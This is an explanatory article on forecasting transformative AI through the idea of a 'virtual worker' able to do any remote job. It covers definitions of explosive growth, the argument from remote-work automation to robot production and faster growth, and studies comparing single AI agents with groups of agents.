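# The virtual worker: AI that can do any remote job, and whether it would bring robots and explosive growth

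## Transformative AI, explosive growth and the argument in outline

A virtual worker is a hypothetical AI system, or a group of AI systems working together, that could do any task a top human professional can do through a computer and an internet connection. Some forecasters treat the arrival of such a system as the key event for predicting when AI will change the world economy as much as the industrial revolution did. They argue that an AI that could do every kind of desk work could also operate machinery and design more of it, and that an economy able to manufacture its own robot workers would grow far faster than any on record. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a recent and fairly complete version of this argument.

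Binder works at Coefficient Giving, an organisation that makes grants for work on the risks of advanced AI. When it was called Open Philanthropy, its staff settled most of the terms that the debate still uses. Those terms reflect a funder's need to know how large an effect AI might have and how soon.

### Transformative AI

Open Philanthropy wanted a word for AI that mattered on the largest historical scale, whatever the AI looked like inside. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He conceded that this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a longer definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough:

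- AI systems could perform all the functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of world wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

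Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought anything meeting the long one would quite likely meet the short one. Both are looser than the better-known idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to be transformative, even if it were useless at many things people do easily.

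By 2019 Open Philanthropy had found that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to expect a much smaller change. To show the scale it meant, *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser 2019) charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. By that standard, AI that had only as much effect as computers have had so far would not be transformative.

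### Explosive growth

A comparison with the industrial revolution gives only a rough sense of the size of the change. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, gave a specific figure in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

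Her colleague Tom Davidson gave this kind of growth its usual name and threshold in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), which defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) of 30% a year. GWP is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, and it has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. The much longer study behind that post, Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), sets the threshold at more than 30% and notes that Cotra's draft report had used a looser range of about 20 to 30%.

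The 30% threshold is ten times today's growth rate. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, but tenfold increases have some historical precedent. On the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. He warns that the figures for the distant past are highly uncertain.

Growth rates are hard to picture, and doubling times are easier. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a yearly growth rate $g$, written as a fraction, it is

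$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 3% a year, $g$ is 0.03 and $T$ is a little over 23 years. The same calculation gives $T$ for the other rates that matter here.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the rate occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | world economy in the distant past (rough estimate) |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | world economy a few centuries before 1900 (rough estimate) |
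| 3% | about 23 years | world economy since 1900 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | threshold of explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | an economy that doubles every year |

"Ten times as fast" is slightly ambiguous, but the difference does not affect the argument. Cotra's doubling time of two and a half years corresponds to growth of 32% a year, while ten years of 3% growth compressed into one year would be 34%.

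Davidson illustrates the pace with two earlier technologies. Electrification took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950, and at ten times the speed it would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost around $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk, while by 2021 about 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have fitted into four years. He adds that "explosive growth" describes how fast the economy grows, and that such growth would not necessarily be good for anyone.

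Even bold recent scenarios project much slower growth than this. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, model three paths for AI up to 2030. In their "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. An economy growing that fast doubles in about five years, but the rate is only half of Davidson's threshold.

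An economy that has just collapsed can grow very fast for a while as it recovers, so *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a tighter definition, which requires GWP to exceed 130% of its previous maximum. Growth forecasts also differ in what they measure. GWP weighs each good by its price, and prices would change drastically if machines made nearly everything, including more machines. Binder therefore forecasts physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP. When he writes of output doubling every year, that figure can't easily be converted into one comparable with Davidson's 30%.

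### From consequences to abilities

If AI is defined as transformative by its consequences, such as faster growth, nobody can test a newly trained system to find out whether it qualifies, because growth can be measured only after it has happened. The same system might transform the economy in one decade and make little difference in another, depending on how many copies people run, what each copy costs, what the law permits and what other machines are available.

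The effects may also come long after their cause. In a footnote, Muehlhauser suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution's impact may already have been more or less guaranteed, although most of it had yet to occur. Someone waiting for it to show up in growth statistics would have noticed very late. He expects that AI could follow the same pattern, with developments in a few decades fixing an outcome that people see only afterwards.

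Karnofsky thought transformative AI was hard to forecast because the question combined long timescales, vague concepts and a lack of detailed public analysis, which he associated with developments that are nearly impossible to predict. He committed only to a probability of at least 10% that it would arrive within twenty years, a figure he called moderately robust, and had high confidence that the probability was at least 1%.

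Filan raised the concern with Cotra that forecasters might be unsure what they are forecasting if the definition leaves out what the program does. She agreed that the definition wasn't concrete, but defended it because it let people discuss the stakes without first settling whether the AI would be a single program or whether it could have feelings. She still needed something more definite for the forecast itself.

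As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she replaced the original question with another, asking in which year a project might be able to afford the computation needed to train one "transformative model", a single AI model whose many copies would together matter as much as the industrial revolution. Computation can be measured by counting the arithmetic operations a computer performs. To estimate how many such a model would need, she had to picture what it could do.

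Cotra pictured a "virtual human", a model that could do the range of things a human worker does remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She told Filan that she thought this would be enough for a transformation, and probably not much more than was needed. A model with some gaps might also be enough, but not one that fell far short of people in many respects, at least if it appeared in the economy of the time. Even with this picture, estimates of the computation needed for training spanned some 22 orders of magnitude. The picture seems to have mattered more than the formal definition of transformative AI. In its summary, Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have based her estimates on the same comparisons with the brain and evolution if she had defined the term somewhat differently.

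Other forecasters made similar substitutions. In the Cold Takes blog series *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky replaced transformative AI with "PASTA", his name for AI that could do everything in scientific and technological work that formerly required a human. *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between three forecasters, used remote work instead and asked when AI would be able to automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. The forecasters disagreed despite having a definite test, but events can eventually show who was closest, unlike in an argument over whether some change rivals the industrial revolution.

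Defining an AI by its abilities leaves open what its consequences would be. A virtual worker could not lift a box or handle a test tube, so it may not meet Karnofsky's conditions about most of the world's jobs and all the functions of a scientist. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that automating every remote job would raise output significantly but probably would not cause explosive growth by itself, because most jobs require a worker to act on the physical world. Anyone who uses the virtual worker as a stand-in for transformative AI therefore needs to explain how one leads to the other.

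### The argument in five premises

That account has five steps:

1. A virtual worker can do all remote work, including research and engineering.
2. It can learn to control machines.
3. Suitable machines exist, or engineers can design them quickly.
4. Industry can build them in large numbers within a few years.
5. An economy that can manufacture its own labour grows explosively.

If all five premises hold, explosive growth becomes possible within years of the first virtual worker. Premise 1 nearly restates the definition of a virtual worker, but its last words are important. Much of the work of writing a robot's control software, designing its joints and planning the factory that makes it can be done remotely, so virtual workers could supply the engineering that the later premises depend on.

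Premise 2 is that such an AI could control machines. Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote work would have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them. On this view, the AI would lack only a body. People already do physical work by controlling machines remotely, which is called teleoperation. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. The argument is that an AI could replace the human operator.

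Premise 3 concerns robot bodies. Binder points out that industrial arms have surpassed human arms in precision and force for over half a century. But they could neither see nor think, so programmers had to specify every motion in advance, at great expense. On this view, robots lacked competent control. Where today's machines are inadequate, the argument relies on the engineers supplied by premise 1 to improve them.

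Premise 4 is about quantity. A company can copy software as often as its computers allow, whereas each robot needs its own motors, metal and time on a production line. Denain and Rivière (2026) start from this contrast in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks, which would create nearly unlimited demand, and then examine how quickly factories and component suppliers could respond. Binder expects production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years.

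Davidson uses laptops to explain the idea behind premise 5, which concerns growth. Giving a billion of the best laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise output. A second billion would raise it by less, and after ten billion, another billion would hardly matter because nobody would be left to use them. Extra excavators would likewise add little without drivers. But if the economy could also produce the laptop's user and the excavator's driver, a shortage of workers would no longer limit how much another machine could add, and output could go back into making more machines and more labour together. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the remaining limit is how fast factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves.

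This is easily confused with another route to explosive growth, Karnofsky's PASTA scenario, in which AI systems produce ideas that lead to more and better AI systems, which then produce further ideas. Premise 5 needs no new ideas, and Binder holds technology fixed throughout his calculation. Trammell and Korinek (2023) also separate the two routes in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

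The five premises concern what would follow from a virtual worker, not when one will arrive. Davidson separated these two questions when he put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He combined a probability above 30% that human-level AI comes early enough with a probability above one third that explosive growth follows if it does. The premises bear on the second probability. The effect of a false premise depends on which one it is. If AI could not control machines, or if no suitable machines were available, people would still do the physical work and their number would limit output, whereas robots that were merely slow to build would only delay the growth.

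## What counts as a virtual worker

A virtual worker is an AI that can do any task that a top human professional can do through a computer and an internet connection. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, so the wording of that definition matters. A forecaster can read each part of it strictly or loosely, and systems that meet the loose readings might arrive years before systems that meet the strict ones.

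In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra described a panel where loose terms caused confusion. The moderator had defined AGI as something very extreme. People there expected that within five years AI would be able to do everything the best human experts can do, and that over the following ten years it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When she pressed some of them on the apparent tension, they quickly backed off, asked what AGI really meant and said that in a way it already existed.

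### Where the idea comes from

The idea of the virtual worker developed in Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI (TAI). In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) considered what a single model trained that year would have had to do to make growth ten times faster. It could either automate so many jobs that large parts of the economy would soon move at the faster pace of AI workers, or speed up research on some other powerful technology by much more than tenfold. For the first, the model would have to be "a relatively close substitute for an arbitrary human". For the second, she pictured an "automated scientist/engineer" that could do the hardest parts of the research.

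The "virtual human" she described to Filan a year later was explicitly limited to remote work. She did not expect developers to build exactly this, since a real system might be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Forecasters who discussed her work also used the name "virtual professional", and understood her criteria for it to include superhuman speed and a lower cost than a human's. One of them suggested defining AGI as a virtual professional that need not be fast or cheap.

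The comparison has since become a common way to explain AI agents to outsiders. Kokotajlo, describing his scenario *AI 2027* to the journalist Ross Douthat, said one can think of an agent as a remote worker, except that the worker is virtual.

### Any task

Some versions of the threshold count jobs and others count tasks. The difference is larger than it looks, because a job is a bundle of tasks and an AI that fails at one of them can't take over the whole job. Suppose that every remote job consists of 20 tasks and that an AI can do 99% of all remote tasks, with its failures scattered at random. The share of jobs it can do completely is

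$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Almost a fifth of the jobs would still need a person for at least one task. To take over 99% of the jobs, the AI would need to be able to do about 99.95% of the tasks. This is a toy calculation, and real failures would probably cluster in particular jobs, which would narrow the gap between the share of tasks the AI can do and the share of jobs it can take over.

A count of tasks also includes work from jobs that aren't remote. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* treats work as remote if someone could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, and estimates that about 34% of job tasks qualify. Some of those tasks are part of jobs that can't be done entirely from home, such as preparing a budget for a building site that one also has to manage in person. A virtual worker could prepare the budget but leave the rest of the job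 to the site manager.

*AI Timelines* set the threshold at 99% of current fully remote jobs, a wording the host took from one of Cotra's slide decks. He called it very far from perfect and suspected that most people would expect AI to reach it later than whatever they had in mind when they talked about AI timelines. Excluding 1% of jobs avoids arguments about the few in which customers insist on a human. But an AI could meet this threshold and still lack an ability that matters later in the argument.

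The word "current" also fixes the list of jobs at 2023, the date of the dialogue. Cotra had pointed out that automating some share of human labour usually reduces employment by much less, because new technology creates new work. Machines now do most of the labour that people did in 1500, which was mostly farming, and her understanding was that such waves of automation had little or no long-term effect on the share of people who were employable. An AI could therefore do 99% of the remote jobs of 2023 while people worked in newer remote jobs that it couldn't do. The definition of a virtual worker is stricter because it has no date and so covers the new jobs as well.

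"Any task" also includes very long ones. The host of *AI Timelines* contrasted balancing a broom, where a person finds out within a second whether a movement worked, with running a company, where they may wait months or years. Cotra thought in 2020 that models trained only on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of human labour, including customer service calls and routine programming. A system that could do every task of up to a day would be worth far more than those models. But it would not be a virtual worker, because a person would still have to run any project that took a year, such as designing a new robot and the factory to build it.

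### A top human

The standard in Cotra's draft is an "arbitrary human", who is much easier to match than the best person in each field. She has since used a higher threshold, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which she described in her interview with Wiblin as AI that does better than the best humans at any task one can do remotely on a computer.

Nobody is a top lawyer, chip designer and animator at once, so an AI that meets the "top human" standard in every field would be more capable than any one person. It need not be more capable than a large organisation of experts. The standard is therefore lower than superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

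The standard matters more for some premises than for others. A competent professional can handle the paperwork, purchasing and scheduling that make up much of the remote work in a factory. Premises 3 and 4 require more, because they depend on virtual workers designing machines that human engineers have not managed to design. A million average engineers might succeed by trying many more options, but they also may not, so an argument that depends on first-rate engineering should assume an AI capable of it.

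### Cost, speed, supervision and learning

The definition sets no limit on what the AI costs, whereas Karnofsky's condition about jobs and Cotra's virtual human both assume a cost close to a person's. Without a limit, a system that cost $10,000 an hour to run would qualify, though hardly any employer would use it. The later premises concern an economy with abundant AI labour, so they require AI that is cheap to run.

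Speed is more complicated because some tasks must be done faster than others. Cotra collected some figures on human speed for her draft. English speakers say about 2.5 words per second in conversation and read about four, while a good typist types slightly more than one. Average reaction time is around 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots and competitive video game players get close to 100. If each run through a neural network produced one action, matching human reactions would take four to ten runs per second. A slow AI could compensate on many office tasks by working through the night or running in more copies, but it could not do so in a live negotiation, and even less when controlling a moving machine.

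A virtual worker can have some supervision, since human remote workers also get instructions and have their work reviewed. The sensible limit is the amount a human in the same position would need. Cotra's own sketch of automated customer service allowed for a person to step in when necessary. This might save a company most of its call-centre wages, but the person who steps in is still doing part of the job, and probably the hardest part.

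Learning on the job may be the most demanding condition. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does, and the AI systems of 2020 were far less efficient. Professional players of the competitive video games StarCraft and DOTA generally train for a few years. The AI system AlphaStar had played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's DOTA system had played 7,000 years of DOTA. The language model GPT-3 had processed text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, but it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

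By 2023 she had relaxed this requirement somewhat. In *AI Timelines* she said that transformative AI was possible without strong human-like learning from context, though it would probably take "more faff". That may be right for transformative AI, but it is harder to accept for a virtual worker, because many remote jobs depend on knowledge that no training data contains, such as what a client agreed to last month or why a company's software has a strange workaround.

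New human employees need time to learn a job, so a fair comparison gives the AI the same few weeks to learn, with access to the same documents and colleagues. The AI still depends on human labour if engineers have to gather data and retrain it for every new position. If it can arrange its own retraining, that dependence is gone, and it doesn't much matter whether the process resembles human learning.

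### Close variants

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an agent that joins a company like a new employee, uses the same software and messaging, and can work on its own for weeks to complete a project. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use every interface available to a human working remotely.

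| Version | Range of work | Standard | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's virtual human (2021) | what a human worker can do remotely | about as good as the worker | similar cost and speed |
| *AI Timelines* (2023) | 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time | good enough to replace the worker | none stated |
| Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker (2024) | the work of a remote colleague, including projects of several weeks | comparable to a human employee | fits into a company without special arrangements |
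| Amodei's powerful AI (2024) | most relevant fields | above a Nobel Prize winner | 10 to 100 times human speed; can control robots through a computer |
| Cotra's top-human-expert-dominating AI | any remote computer task | better than the best humans | none stated |
| Binder (2026) | essentially all remote tasks | good enough to automate the task | none stated |

Binder's definition is among the easier ones to satisfy. He chose it because it was enough for his argument, and he stresses that it demands much less than superintelligence or Amodei's powerful AI. Aschenbrenner's definition differs from the others by emphasising that an employer can use a drop-in worker without reorganising the company around it. This affects how quickly firms adopt the AI more than what it can ultimately do.

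All of these concern what AI is able to do. Firms could take a long time to hand over work that AI could automate, but the threshold for a virtual worker is met once AI is able to do the work.

### Science, all work and survival without humans

PASTA, Karnofsky's name for AI that could take over the human work behind scientific and technological progress, is a different kind of threshold. An AI could meet it and still be very bad at remote jobs such as tax law and divorce mediation. A virtual worker might not meet it, because much of science needs laboratory work, which the AI cannot do without machines to control.

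A system could also become very good at one branch of research without the breadth of a virtual worker. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra thought developers could probably speed up AI research with models trained directly for machine-learning engineering, even if those models were worse than people at transferring skills to unfamiliar fields. Anyone mainly concerned with accelerating science may therefore care more about PASTA, but the argument about robots and growth depends on an AI that can also do the dull parts of running a factory.

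Economists often start from a broader threshold. Restrepo (2025), in a chapter on the long-run effects of AGI on growth and wages, assumes that AGI makes it feasible to perform all economically valuable work using computation. This includes physical work, so his conclusions about growth don't directly apply to an AI that can only do remote work and has yet to lead to robots. He also separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, even though AI could do it.

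The most demanding of these thresholds is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could sustain themselves and keep growing their own population if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when this could happen. Cotra, who came up with the concept, thinks it is nearly imminent. She now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, believes it might never happen. Part of the discussion is about humanoid robots and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but have not written down.

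An AI system that can do any remote job could still fail Cotra's test of self-sufficiency. If everyone died tomorrow, it could stop within days, because it would run only until the power stations needed attention. To be self-sufficient, AI systems would need not only intelligence but also enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to replace every part that wears out. They would not need many of the skills required of a virtual worker, such as writing advertising copy, which would be of little use without human customers.

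Explosive growth does not require AI systems to be self-sufficient, because people would still be available to work. Binder expects them to take on the tasks that are hardest to automate while robot production expands. If 2% of the necessary work could not be automated, AI systems would be unable to survive alone, but an economy with billions of people could still grow a great deal before it ran short of workers for that 2%.

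### Whether teleoperation is remote work

The word "remote" causes the most trouble for the argument. Its meaning seems clear for programmers and accountants, but it is harder to apply to three other workers, each for a different reason. All three work at a distance from the physical thing they are working on.

An engineer on a video call guides a technician through the repair of a pump. The engineer does everything through a laptop, so the work is remote under any definition, and a virtual worker could do it. But the repair still needs a technician on site. An AI in the engineer's place would affect the physical world only through technicians, and the number available would limit how much it could achieve.

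Taken literally, the definition also covers an operator who drives a quarry excavator from an office, because the camera images and joystick movements all travel over a network. The definition mentions only a computer, but needing joysticks shouldn't exclude the job, since an illustrator who needs a drawing tablet can still work from home.

In robotic surgery, the surgeon moves the instruments from a console, which can be done over a network. The operation also needs people beside the patient to position the robot, change its instruments and take over if something goes wrong. A threshold that counts only fully remote jobs would therefore exclude surgery, while one that counts remote tasks would include the surgeon's hand movements but not the whole operation.

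Read literally, the definition includes whatever a top human "could" do through a computer, which depends on what machines the computer can control. If someone started selling an excellent humanoid robot with a remote control, plumbing and roofing would become remote tasks. An AI that had qualified as a virtual worker might then no longer qualify, even though the AI itself hadn't changed. Anyone who counts teleoperation as remote work therefore has to say which machines count, and the natural choice is those that people can already operate well from a distance.

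With that addition, premise 2 becomes partly true by definition. If a virtual worker can do everything a remote operator can do, it can control excavators, undersea manipulators and surgical robots, because human operators control them. The premise would still need support for other machines and for tasks that human operators can't do remotely. Teleoperation is often clumsy, so when a human with a headset and two joysticks fails at a task, we learn little about whether an AI could do it with the same robot.

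If premise 2 is secured this way, the virtual worker must be able to operate on patients and dig trenches, which makes it harder to build than an AI that writes software and reports. It therefore arrives later, or at least nobody can infer its arrival from success at office work. Someone who takes a forecast date for AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs, and then assumes that this AI can drive an excavator, has changed the definition. Few remote jobs consist of operating machines, so all of them might fall within the remaining 1%. Amodei avoids this problem by stating that powerful AI can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, so his definition already contains premise 2.

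Binder objects to leaving machine operation out. He writes that one could "gerrymander" the definition of AGI to cover programming and paperwork but exclude such tasks. He concedes that such a system is logically possible but doubts that technology will develop that way. He gives the same reason as for premise 2, that an AI that had mastered all remote work would already have the skills for controlling machines. People learn to operate a machine passably within a few hours and proficiently within months, and he expects such an AI to learn in much the same way.

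This complaint about definitions is only partly fair. It applies to someone who accepts that "remote" covers everything a person can do over a network, then excludes excavators because the conclusion is unwelcome. But the narrow reading has an ordinary justification, since most remote workers do desk work. Binder draws a similar line himself when he sorts the labour needed by an economy that builds its own robots and chips. He separates the operation of machines such as cars and cranes, about 6% of the total, from the work a remote worker could handle. He does this because those machines would first need extra sensors, but it shows that the distinction is useful even for his purposes.

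Binder's remaining claim is a prediction that certain skills will arrive together, and his wording weakens it. A system that can do any remote task must be able to beat professional video game players, whose reactions are among the fastest of any humans, so it must be capable of some form of real-time control. A system that can do "essentially all" remote tasks, which is Binder's threshold, might lack that ability, because most remote work allows time to think. A mechanical engineer usually has an afternoon to predict how a part will move, while an excavator operator has a fraction of a second to make a similar prediction.

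Binder may still be right that the skills will arrive together, but the evidence for that has to come from AI systems and robots. The argument is easier to check if "remote" keeps its everyday meaning of desk work and controlling machines is treated as a separate ability that a virtual worker may or may not have.

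## One system or several working together

By definition, a virtual worker can be a single AI system or a group of them, and people who use the term picture different arrangements. Some picture one model that can do every remote task itself. Others picture copies of one model splitting a project between them, like employees who all had the same training. A virtual worker could also be a group of specialist systems, with one for contracts, another for circuit design and another for bookkeeping, that together cover all remote work although none could do much of it alone.

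A company that needs a tax return or a gearbox design has little reason to care whether one AI system or several produced it. The company pays for finished work, and it can judge the price, quality and delivery date without knowing how many systems took part. Companies already buy work from law firms and engineering consultancies this way. Economists can also ignore the difference. Their growth models usually treat labour as a quantity, so the equations are the same whether one program supplies it or ten thousand do.

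But the argument about robots requires more than ordinary labour, because premise 3 relies on virtual workers to design machines that nobody has built before. A group of systems can do this as well as a single model only if it can take on tasks its builders didn't foresee and pass work from one system to the next without too many errors.

### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the fullest case for a collection of specialists. Drexler starts with something people want done and asks how engineers could build a system to do it. The answer is usually a combination of narrower services, some of which coordinate the others. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be another program. Much discussion of advanced AI at the time instead imagined a single mind-like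 agent with its own goals.

Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, and his main evidence is how people already organise difficult work. A chemical company needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, financial managers and people who deal with customers. One reason they specialise is that nobody lives long enough to learn all four jobs well. But Drexler thinks specialisation would be useful even without that limit, because the four jobs have little to do with each other from day to day and a manager can coordinate them without knowing most of what each specialist knows. He also cites a 2017 translation system in which one component sent each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them.

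Drexler's most relevant example is engineering design. One AI service would talk to the client about what they want, and another would turn the conversation into a formal specification. A third would propose designs, simulate them and score the results, then store the good ones in a library for later projects. Human engineers organise design in much the same way. Drexler argues that a single model would still have to do all these tasks, but internally, where people couldn't see them.

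None of this makes the collection general, since it could offer ten thousand services and still be useless for the next task. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, so his collection has to include a service that develops new services. He pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles, with gaps between them. When a task falls into a gap, a system that specialises in training other systems produces a new service. If that fails, broader research services look for new training methods, data and network designs. Each fallback covers more tasks but costs more and takes longer the first time someone uses it.

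With that addition, he argues, the collection is general AI. This seems right as a matter of definition, but it puts nearly all the difficulty into the service that builds the others. If human engineers still do that job, the collection is a large catalogue of software that grows only as fast as they can add to it.

Drexler was writing before general-purpose language models became the usual starting point for AI products, and he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. Developers have since trained models on text from almost every field, and they often create "specialists" by giving the same model different instructions. That makes a pure collection of narrow systems look less likely than it did in 2019. His point about how complex work is structured still holds, because even copies of a general model have to divide up a large project.

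### Tasks that nobody has listed

Suppose a collection of specialist AI systems can do every remote task that anyone does today. It would pass any test based on a fixed list of those tasks, including the one in *AI Timelines*. A company then asks it to design a robot hand. Much of the work is familiar, such as calculating stresses, drawing parts and ordering motors. But the prototype's artificial tendons fray after a few thousand grips. The cause might be the material, the shape of a pulley or control software that pulls too hard, and each possibility belongs to a different specialist. Somebody has to notice that the problem may fall outside any one specialty and devise a test to distinguish between the possible causes.

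In a firm, an experienced engineer would do that, but in the collection the coordinating service has to, so it must understand materials, mechanics and software well enough to see what each specialist is missing. A coordinator that can do this for any project is already close to a general model.

Drexler's fallback of building a new service could also work, but the delays could add up. If each new service took a week to develop, a hundred surprises, one after another, would add almost two years to the project. A model that can work out an unfamiliar problem as it goes avoids most of that delay.

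A team of copies has a different weakness. It can do more work than one copy, but every copy has the same abilities. The whole team can learn the unfamiliar parts of the job if one copy can. But if one copy can't diagnose the frayed tendons, a thousand copies probably can't either, unless they can try a great many fixes and test each one easily.

### What hand-offs do to reliability

Dividing work also creates hand-offs. Take a project with ten steps, each of which goes right 95% of the time, and suppose that one uncorrected error anywhere ruins the result. The chance that all ten steps succeed is

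$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Now add a check after each step that catches and corrects four errors out of five. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success becomes

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

Longer projects are far less forgiving.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps succeed | 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

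The same arithmetic applies to one model that does all ten steps itself, so it isn't an argument against groups. The case for a group depends on whether it makes each step more or less reliable, and it can do either. A system that takes over half-finished work may not receive something it needs. Ten steps have nine hand-offs, and if each loses something essential 2% of the time, the unchecked project succeeds only 50% of the time. But a system that comes to the work fresh may notice a mistake missed by the system that did the work.

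A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two independent checkers that each catch four in five errors would together catch 24 in 25, raising each step's success rate from 99% with one checker to 99.8%. If both are copies of the same model and overlook the same errors, the rate stays at 99%. This is one way different specialists could do better than copies.

### Experiments on groups of agents

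AI agents are language models that work in steps, use tools such as a search engine and respond to what they find. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with groups of agents on questions that require combining several facts. Each side could use the same number of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, for its reasoning. Single agents consistently did as well as groups or better.

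The study explains this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Suppose one agent reads a document $X$ and writes a summary $Y$, and a second agent produces an answer $Z$ from the summary alone. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The second agent can't recover what the summary left out. This is equally true of people who write memos to each other. Companies put up with it because no employee could read everything, so the result counts against groups mainly when one agent could have handled all the material.

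Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested each model alone and in four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In a centralised group, one agent assigned work to the others and combined their results. In a decentralised group, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid group had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. Every arrangement used the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

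| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of group | Change with best group | Change with worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −39% | −70% |

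The changes are relative to the single agent's score and averaged −0.3% across all the groups. Whether a group helped depended mostly on whether the task divided naturally into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combined the findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and placing the blocks. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent did useful work, because looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

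Kim and colleagues also conclude that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is less certain than it looks, because it is based on a statistical interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. That interaction is no longer significant once they account for all 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. The office tasks are also an exception, since debate slightly improved on the single agent's score of 63%.

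Their data on checking suggest that catching four errors in five is optimistic. Groups in which agents checked each other's work made about 23% fewer factual errors than single agents. If checking cut errors by that much at each step of the ten-step project, the chance of success would rise from 60% to 67%, well short of 90%.

These experiments don't show that large groups of AI workers can't succeed. The average run had a budget of only 4,800 reasoning tokens, which the agents had to share. The number of turns roughly tripled when the group doubled in size, leaving each agent little to think with. An equal budget tests whether a group uses computation efficiently, but an employer with a difficult project can often pay for more. The experiments also provide little evidence about groups of specialists, because the agents differed mainly in size and instructions, not in their training.

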